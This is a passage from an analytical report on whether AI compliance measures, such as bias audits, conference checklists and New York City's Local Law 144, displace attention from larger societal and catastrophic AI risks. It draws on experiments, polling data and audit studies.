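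Even that estimate would answer only part of the question. The immediate risks in these experiments included narrow harms such as biased decisions, but also misinformation and job losses, which can be societal harms. Unlike participants in the preemption experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's participants were not told that a company or government had acted on a problem. Good news of that kind, such as a successful audit, could move concern in the opposite direction from a headline about bias.

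Some indirect evidence suggests that attention to present harms increases concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include advocacy and campaign professionals, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. But this concern may not extend to catastrophe. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may want retraining or unemployment benefits and have no opinion on how developers should test their most capable models.

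### Managers who read about regulation

An experiment on company managers comes closer to compliance measures because participants read about actual or proposed rules. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior*, surveyed 1,245 US managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of five short texts:

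- One described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have required large companies to assess their AI systems and disclose their effects on safety, bias and privacy, among other things.
- One described the approach of the federal agency that regulates the manager's industry.
- One explained that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI.
- One described California's data privacy law.
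- The control text mentioned bias, safety, privacy and transparency but not regulation.

The control group also read about AI's problems, so any difference between the groups reflects the information about rules rather than a reminder that AI can do harm.

Managers then rated the importance of five ethical issues. All four texts about regulation significantly raised the importance they gave to safety and accidents. The texts on existing laws and on data privacy also raised the importance of privacy, and the text on industry regulators raised that of transparency. Seven of the 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about one. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, reports that information about regulation increased the perceived importance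 of safety, privacy, bias and transparency. The evidence is weakest for bias, the subject of most audits. In the 2019 working paper, only the text on industry regulators detectably changed the importance managers gave to bias, and only at the 10% level.

These results suggest that rules can increase attention to the issues they cover. A manager who learns that the government cares about an issue has a new reason to take it seriously, because neglecting it could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. However, the issues that gained importance were not always the ones the rules covered. The text on the Algorithmic Accountability Act mentioned bias and privacy but did not noticeably raise the importance managers gave to either. The text on California's privacy law was about personal data, but it raised the importance they gave to safety. A rule about one problem may therefore make managers more careful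 about a related one.

Election manipulation and catastrophe are much further removed from data privacy, and Lee and colleagues did not ask about risks of that kind. Their closest question to a societal harm concerned layoffs and other labour issues, which most of the texts did not mention. None of the texts significantly changed how important managers considered these issues. All four estimates were slightly positive, and their margins of error make a fall of more than about 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. This is modest evidence against crowding out, but managers may have been thinking of their own staff rather than of unemployment across the economy.

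Reading about regulation also made managers more cautious about using AI. On average, they planned to adopt it in 3.4 business processes over the following year. The text on the Algorithmic Accountability Act reduced this number by 0.55, or about 16%, and the text on existing laws reduced it by 0.62. If managers acted on these intentions, such rules might reduce some societal harms without anyone paying attention to those harms, because a harm that comes from thousands of companies using similar systems becomes smaller if fewer companies use them.

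Lee and colleagues also asked managers to divide a hypothetical AI budget among six purposes, so a larger share for one purpose left less for the others. Managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act gave about 3 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, which Cuéllar and colleagues describe as including ethical issues. These managers took the money mainly from training staff to use AI and buying AI software. None of the six purposes was work on societal or catastrophic risks, so the exercise could not show whether compliance takes money from such work, which most retailers and hospitals probably do not do.

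### Stories that prompt people to look for harms

How people search for harms may matter as much as how worried they are. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to fill in part of a "model card", a standard form that describes an AI system's uses and risks. Each participant had to describe at least two possible benefits and two possible harms of an AI health tool, such as an app that infers stress from a video of someone's face.

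All participants first attended a tutorial. One group of 15 then filled in the form right away. Another 15 read two short stories about the system, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one. In a typical bad story, a student smiles to hide suicidal thoughts, the software reports a low risk of depression, and the therapist skips the usual questions about suicide. The remaining 15 had a discussion of about 15 minutes based on such stories, with chatbots playing a moderator and two experts, before they filled in the form.

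Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured their variety with Shannon entropy. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the types, where *p* is a type's share of the named harms. It is 0 if everyone names the same type of harm, 1 if the answers split evenly between two types, and 2 if they split evenly among four. The maximum for 17 types is about 4.09. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

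| Group | Harms named | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types | Share in the control group's three commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 62 | 2.33 | 5 | 79% |
| Stories | 69 | 2.93 | 8 | 61% |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 3.70 | 13 | 43% |

The three most common types of harm in the control group were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The stories and discussion led people to name other types of harm but hardly increased the total. The three common types were mentioned 49 times in the control group and 29 times in the discussion group. When people have to give only a few examples, prompting them to think of one type of harm makes them less likely to name others. This small-scale crowding out can work in either direction. People might omit societal harms on a form with questions mainly about bias, or privacy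 harms on a form with questions about elections.

Without any prompt, people tended to name harms to individual users, and even the discussion group rarely went beyond them. It named two cultural harms and one political or civic harm, while the other groups named none. This difference could easily be due to chance, since if three such harms were randomly distributed among the 130 named by the control and discussion groups, all three would be in the discussion group about 14% of the time. The stories were about individual patients, and several showed software misreading someone's culture, so participants may partly have repeated what they had just read. People searching for large risks would probably need prompts about them.

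The increase in variety is large, but the statistical tests exaggerate how certain it is. Zhao and colleagues report test statistics in the hundreds, which are hard to get from 45 people unless the calculation treated computer-generated resamples of the data as new observations. The two people who sorted the harms also agreed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues present the study as exploratory and note that they measured the variety of the harms, not how serious or plausible they were.

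The experiment does not show whether forms and checklists narrow people's thinking, because every group filled in the same form. Adding one group with a checklist about bias and another with a checklist that includes societal harms would directly test the tick-box critique.

### Individual answers and institutional decisions

Like the experiments on support for regulation, these measured what people said after brief exposure, while critics of compliance measures worry about effects over years. Repetition could make a small effect larger, or people could forget a headline by the next day. A manager paying for an audit from a real budget may also cut something that the hypothetical budget didn't include.

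A larger gap is that none of these studies observed an institution. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, consider the distraction claim contested for this reason. In their view, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but it leaves open how institutions set their agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention.

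Institutions can run short of attention even when the people in them do not. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hearing days a year for AI and spends five on discrimination and five on large risks. A new audit law then requires three extra days of hearings on the audits, and the committee takes them from large risks, leaving two. Its members may be as worried about those risks as before, and would say so in any survey, so only a record of how the committee used its time would reveal the change.

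## Measured attention in research, policy debate and public opinion

Researchers, legislators and foundations leave records of what they work on, and pollsters have asked the public about AI for several years. If compliance measures take attention away from large societal risks, interest in those risks should have fallen as the measures spread, or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Slower growth would be much harder to see in the records than a fall.

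### A conference checklist in practice

Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers process human language, has its own compliance measure. Anyone who submits a paper to EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, must complete the Responsible NLP Research Checklist. In 2025 the organisers published the answers for accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

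The checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Most concern good scientific practice, such as whether they cited the creators of a dataset or reported how much computing power they used. Only one asks whether they discussed potential risks of the work, such as misuse, bias or surveillance. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed this question. They examined 223 "no" answers to it, equal to about 12% of the papers in the conference's main track. Most of the 53% therefore probably chose "not applicable", which requires no explanation.

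Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why, but 17.1% of those who answered "no" to the question about risks left the explanation blank, the highest rate for any question. The rate was 3.1% for a question about whether the paper discloses the use of AI assistants. Answers on data ethics were also poor. The question about checking data for personal information and offensive content had the largest share of "not applicable" answers. Many authors may have assumed that the public datasets they used were safe, or may not have checked, and the answers don't show which.

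Across all questions, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" in the main track were empty or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude test of quality, since one of Jinnath and Zhao's examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has only eight words. Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-track papers, the authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a follow-up that only makes sense after a "yes". For example, some said they had used no datasets, code or models and then said they had documented them.

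These results support the tick-box critique's claim that people fill in forms without much thought, but they don't show that the checklist makes authors think less about risks. Some of the 47% who did not dismiss the question may have written about risks only because the checklist asked. The checklist has probably helped if 30% of similar papers discussed risks before it existed, but it may have done damage if 60% did. A "yes" also doesn't always mean that a paper discusses risks, because some authors pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

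### What researchers measure

Auditors and regulators can check a harm more easily if somebody has worked out how to measure it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles, taken from 257 papers, mostly in computing. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Seven other principles, including dignity, solidarity and sustainability, share about 10%. (Some measures count under more than one principle.)

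Most of the measures examine a model or its output in isolation. Of the few that cover a whole system, most estimate its energy use. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later suffered. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring, although many societal harms build up slowly. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few papers discussed where to set the threshold.

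Rismani and colleagues also sorted the measures by type of harm. About a quarter of the 791 measures (205) concern "social system harm", meaning adverse effects on society at large, but all of these are about either environmental impact or how well people can understand a system. One, for instance, hides the features that an explanation describes as important and records how much worse the model then performs. This tests whether the explanation is accurate, not how the system affects society. None of the 791 measures covers cultural, socio-economic or political harm, so an auditor could not use this collection to assess damage to elections.

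This is good evidence of insufficiency, but the search was for papers about ethical principles. Political scientists who study AI and elections, or engineers who test whether a model could help build a weapon, would not usually describe their work that way. The search covered papers published up to August 2023, so the collection also misses most research on evaluating large language models.

The collection is weaker evidence of crowding out, because researchers published its measures before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Fairness between groups is also easier to quantify than the health of a democracy, which could explain the imbalance without any law. A doctoral student might choose fairness over democracy as a topic because fairness already has formulas and datasets, and audit laws could strengthen that incentive by creating demand for the formulas.

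### Who works on societal questions

The amount of societal content in AI research rose and fell between 2014 and 2024 without a clear trend, according to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025). (Gilardi also co-wrote the experiments on headlines about extinction.) The three researchers studied 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv. They trained software to recognise sentences that express an ethical value, such as fairness or safety, or deal with a social topic, such as healthcare or misinformation. They then used a language model to identify each paper's main research question and found that 12% of these questions were societal.

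During the same decade, leading AI conferences began asking authors to write about the ethics or social impact of their work. The share of societal content stayed steady, though it should have fallen if this requirement had strongly crowded out interest in society. Because AI research grew enormously, a steady share also means more papers with societal content in total. This helps a legislator looking for evidence on how AI affects unemployment, even if the typical computer scientist thinks about society no more than before.

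The larger problem is that the software does not distinguish between types of concern. It counts papers on biased face recognition, human extinction and the use of AI to read medical scans as equally societal. If papers on fairness had replaced papers on election manipulation one for one, the total would be the same. Markus and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a finer classification as future work. Applying one to the same papers would be one of the more direct tests of crowding out in research.

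The makeup of the teams doing this research changed between 2014 and 2024. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers produced 49.0% of the societal content in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Yet these teams ask a societal question in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers.

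This change could hurt work on large risks if computer scientists tend to turn social problems into properties of a model, like most of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected. Markus and colleagues found that teams of computer scientists produced the most highly relevant papers on all three topics they compared: gender and race, translation, and medical imaging. None of these topics is about elections, jobs or catastrophe, so the comparison does not show whether the change hurts work on large risks.

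Markus and colleagues suggest that the conferences' requirements may have made computer scientists more interested in society, which would be an example of crowding in. They also suggest that the field may have moved from basic methods to applications, or that researchers who combine computing with social science may now count as computer scientists because of where they have published. They did not test any of these explanations.

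### Searches, grants and policy in 2023

In spring 2023, attention to the risk of extinction from AI rose suddenly. An open letter in March called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and in May the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction. The rise allows a rough test of the claim that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. It bears on whether the total attention paid to AI is fixed, though it doesn't involve compliance measures.

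Most indicators from that year suggest that it is not. Google searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 standard deviation higher in the months after the surge than between the launch of ChatGPT and the surge. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 standard deviations higher, while searches for autonomous weapons were 0.5 lower. Several well-known critics of present-day AI, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $110,000 a year over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the group about $440,000 a year over three years.

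Each of these indicators is weak. ChatGPT's success increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, including its ethics. In a statistical model that adjusts for general interest in AI, the estimated effects of interest in extinction on other topics are mostly negligible. The estimates for "AI ethics" and "copyright" are slightly negative, at −0.1 and −0.3 standard deviations, though most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. The estimates also depend on the assumption that no other event affected interest in both extinction and the other topic. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the Ford Foundation may have chosen its recipients before the surge. Or it may have given more because the new focus on extinction worried it, in which case the surge helped the critics.

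The evidence from policy in 2023 is mixed. In October, President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of powerful models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms, so they may have divided the work rather than neglected those harms.

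The US government revoked the executive order in January 2025 and turned to removing barriers to AI development, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The order had introduced provisions on civil rights and safety together, and the revocation ended both. The change of government affected both far more than either is likely to have affected the other.

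A better record would sort bills, news stories and grants by type of risk, starting before the first audit laws. Even then, differences in the counts might not reflect differences in attention. A legislature might introduce 30 bills on deepfakes and one on catastrophic risk because deepfakes touch many areas of law, such as elections, fraud and pornography, while a single bill could cover the largest AI models.

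### Public concern in 2026

US polls in September 2026 found widespread concern about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of the month, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults polled by the AP-NORC research centre that month said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 80% thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so concern about one did not rule out concern about the other.

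By the time of these polls, New York employers had to commission bias audits, certifiers were checking companies' AI management, and the EU had adopted the AI Act. Three-quarters of Americans were nonetheless worried about human survival, so these measures had probably not reassured most people. This is evidence against the strong form of the crowding-out claim, which is that people stop worrying about large risks once auditors and regulators start work on small ones.

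Americans have seen fewer compliance rules than Europeans, so they are not ideal for this test. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) have a better sample in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between invented AI regulation proposals with randomly varied features. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally. Because the features were random, the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a feature shows how much that feature affected their choices.

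Participants chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each. The preference for safety was among the strongest in Germany, where the AI Act applies. It was weakest in India and China, and was not statistically significant in China.

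Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and found that demand for safety was about equally strong in all three. If bias audits and similar measures reassured people, demand should have been weaker for the workplace, because these measures are more common in hiring than in warfare. However, people showed no clear preference between government and company rules for the workplace, while they preferred government rules for policing and warfare. This difference is consistent with preemption, but Lundgren and Tallberg attribute it to companies being the main users of AI at work. Participants were not told about existing measures, and many had probably never heard of any.

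Polls and experiments of this kind cannot rule out a weaker form of crowding out, in which people would worry even more without compliance measures. People can also worry about a risk without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% expected extinction but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely to name AI than voters in general.

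A compliance measure could therefore leave concern about AI unchanged and still affect how people vote. Someone who hears that auditors check AI might still believe that it could end humanity but feel able to vote on other issues. Most voters, though, would probably rank issues such as the cost of living above AI with or without audits.

### When two trends rise together

In repeated surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026) that asked the same question, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Compliance measures also spread between 2021 and 2026, but polls like these don't show why concern changed.

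Suppose the number of bias audits in a hypothetical city triples in two years, while the share of residents worried about AI and elections rises from 40% to 55%. At least three explanations fit these figures, so they are weak evidence on whether compliance measures crowd out attention to large societal risks.

| Explanation | Share worried if there had been no extra audits | Effect of the extra audits |
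|---|---|---|
| Crowding in: the audits reveal bias, which makes people suspicious of AI in general | 45% | +10 points |
| Shared cause: new AI models lead to both more audits and more worry | 55% | None |
| Crowding out: new models alarm people, but the audits reassure some of them | 65% | −10 points |

Comparison with a similar city that had no extra audits would help to distinguish these explanations. If worry there rose from 40% to 60% over the same two years, the audits probably reduced the rise in the first city by about 5 points. This assumes that opinion in the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. Randomised experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's do not need that assumption, but they measure effects only over minutes.

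Pew's figures have no such comparison. Concern jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes a shared cause plausible. It is harder to explain why concern has stayed flat since then, even though AI has become far more capable. Perhaps regulation reassured some people as fast as new models alarmed others, or perhaps most people had made up their minds by 2023.

Concern about extinction from AI has both fallen and risen since 2023. That year, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, the figure in a YouGov survey had fallen to 36%. The end of the 2023 surge in concern is a more likely cause of this fall than crowding out, although the timing also fits crowding out, because the EU adopted the AI Act between the two polls. Google searches about extinction from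 AI had already dropped back by the end of 2023, and YouGov found that concern rose again after March 2025, while the Act was still in place.

In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Audit laws apply to both groups, so they cannot easily explain the difference. Party politics is a more plausible explanation, especially since President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development.

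Differences in wording make it risky to combine polls into one trend. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about the end of the human race. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Our World in Data, the research publication Roser writes for, notes that long-running, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the next audit law would therefore have to start polling before it takes effect, using the same questions in places with and without the law.

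## New York City's bias-audit law in operation

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its bias-audit law for hiring tools, since July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have examined the law in practice, so there is good evidence on whether this narrow rule controls the harm it targets. There is much less evidence on whether it takes effort away from larger problems.

### Which employers must comply

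New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to give each candidate a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not searches for people who haven't applied. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in 2023. The law applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means.

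Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and the interview and CV 30% each, so the law applies. The other is exempt because it weighs all three equally, although a low score could ruin an applicant's chances at either company. Each employer determines for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights.

An employer that the law covers must post a summary of its yearly audit in the jobs section of its website and keep it there for six months after it last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

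The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors.

### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and one of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

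When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200 people, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

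The ratio also leaves out several things that matter to applicants:

- Discrimination by age or disability. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women are over 55, a tool could reject all of them and still have a ratio of 1.00.
- Whether the tool predicts job performance. Choosing applicants by lottery would usually produce a ratio close to 1.00.
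- Whether human recruiters would be more or less biased than the tool.
- Whether many employers are rejecting the same people.

The last of these is the gap found in the pymetrics records. Suppose five employers use the tool from the first example on the same 2,000 applicants. About 420 people would fail at all five if the tool's decisions at each employer were independent, compared with 1,460 if it gave each person the same answer every time. The ratio in all five audits would be 0.80 in either case.

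### Why a missing audit is not proof of a breach

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers and companies from a pilot search for audits, removed businesses too far from New York, and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. In autumn 2023 the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

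Researchers found bias audits from 18 of the employers they checked (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so compliance may differ elsewhere. Including companies from the pilot search probably raised the count.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding no audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit but have chosen not to publish it. It may also send its notices by email or post, or have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these are breaches and others are not, and an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers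 call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

Employers' answers did not settle the matter. Of the 26 that replied to the team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but added a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market breach the four-fifths rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Companies have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under the city's law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case can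 cost much more, though the federal settlement they cite was smaller, at $365,000. But an employer compares the risk of a lawsuit with the fine it expects to pay, which is close to zero if nobody enforces the law.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of work, they had 116 audits from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

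In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and nine in 386 (2.3%) comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The city's sample audit of a CV-screening tool contains 23 ratios. If each one had the same 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

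The audit an employer posts may not reflect its own results, because the law lets companies pool their data with data from other users of the same tool. Pooling can hide a problem at one company, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
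| Pooled audit | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |

Employer A can lawfully post the pooled result. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results had little to do with how the tool treats people.

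Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor leaves these people out of the ratio. Suppose the example with 300 men and 240 women selected also had 100 applicants of unknown sex, all of whom were in fact women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 240 ÷ 1,100, or 21.8%, and the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.73. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.03.

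Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belong to one group, which they accept is unlikely. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure is 28%, which is still high enough to make a published pass unreliable.

The audits are therefore weak evidence for or against bias, and nobody can use them to establish whether hiring discrimination has fallen since 2023. Employers also don't have to keep old audits online, and some replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

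### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found 17 potential violations. It also reports that the auditors made 12 test calls to check how complaints were handled, and only three reached the right place.

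The gap of 17 to one suggests that the city was not looking closely. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and some of those employers might have argued that the law did not cover their tools, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a gap.

The city had received two complaints about the law. Misdirected calls probably explain only part of this. If a quarter of callers got through, two complaints would mean about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people, and people can also complain online. The larger obstacle is probably that applicants rarely know a tool has assessed them, since even trained students usually couldn't find a notice. This knowledge gap, which Smuha also describes in lawsuits, leaves complaint-based enforcement with few cases to investigate.

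Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told a City Council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. These are good reasons for slow progress, but they do not explain why officials overlooked problems at companies they had chosen to check.

The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. That enforcement would benefit DCI's business, since the firm produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

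Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, to run the agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists discrimination by AI among the agency's new concerns. By November the agency had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

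These changes address the shortage of resources that Mayuga described, but employers still have discretion over whether the law applies, which Wright and colleagues consider its main weakness. The agency also has many other priorities, including hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In October 2026 it proposed a rule that would let customers speak to a person instead of a chatbot (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

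### What the law has achieved

Wright and colleagues still defend the law as a first step. They think its most useful effect is making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all. One employer told them it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City. That removes algorithmic bias from hiring for those jobs, but it could increase discrimination if the company's recruiters are more biased than its software.

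The law has also created a market for auditors, and 11 firms produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Those reports now form a public dataset, which was possible only because the audits were published. The researchers drew on flaws in the dataset to make ten recommendations for future laws, such as a central public archive of audits, a standard format, and tests that cover more groups than the current law requires.

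Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, it has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Local Law 144 has no such ban. Illinois legislators may have arrived at this design without drawing on New York's experience.

### Whether the law displaced work on larger problems

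All these problems concern a narrow harm that the law may have failed to control. None of them shows that the law took time or money from work on AI's wider effects on employment, such as job losses. Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues did not look for this effect, because they were studying compliance and audit quality, while the Comptroller was examining enforcement.

The agency's staff had to write rules, hold public hearings and run information sessions without extra resources, so some other work must have suffered. That work was probably ordinary consumer and employment cases rather than anything on automation, since Mayuga described AI as outside the agency's scope.

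The hearing was about the effects of automation on the city's workforce, but most of Mayuga's testimony dealt with Local Law 144. Mayuga deferred to the city's technology office on the bill under discussion, which would have put the agency on a task force on AI and city employees. This could be a small example of displacement, but without Local Law 144 the agency might have had nothing to say about AI.

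The bill also became law. In its final form, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders the technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees, both in hiring and in their daily work. The study does not cover jobs in private companies. The law takes its definition of an automated hiring tool from Local Law 144, so the older law made the new one slightly easier to write, which is crowding in on a very small scale.

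The law may also have taken researchers' time away from other work. Six people spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits for Gerchick and colleagues' paper. But Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, so that time would probably have gone to another project on discrimination rather than one on mass unemployment.

The law could also have reassured people that somebody had dealt with the problems of AI at work. Early news reports encouraged this belief by saying the law required companies to prove that their software was not racist or sexist. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", which no audit of this kind can establish. Such claims may well have reassured employers who read them, but the effect on the public was probably slight, because most people have never seen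 an audit or a notice.

City politicians do not seem to have lost interest in larger risks. In September 2026 the New York City Public Advocate, an elected official who monitors the city government, published *Artificially Inevitable*, which describes Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the country and argues for wider rules. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the City Council was preparing new AI bills that month. At a hearing on 5 October, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Union leaders also testified.

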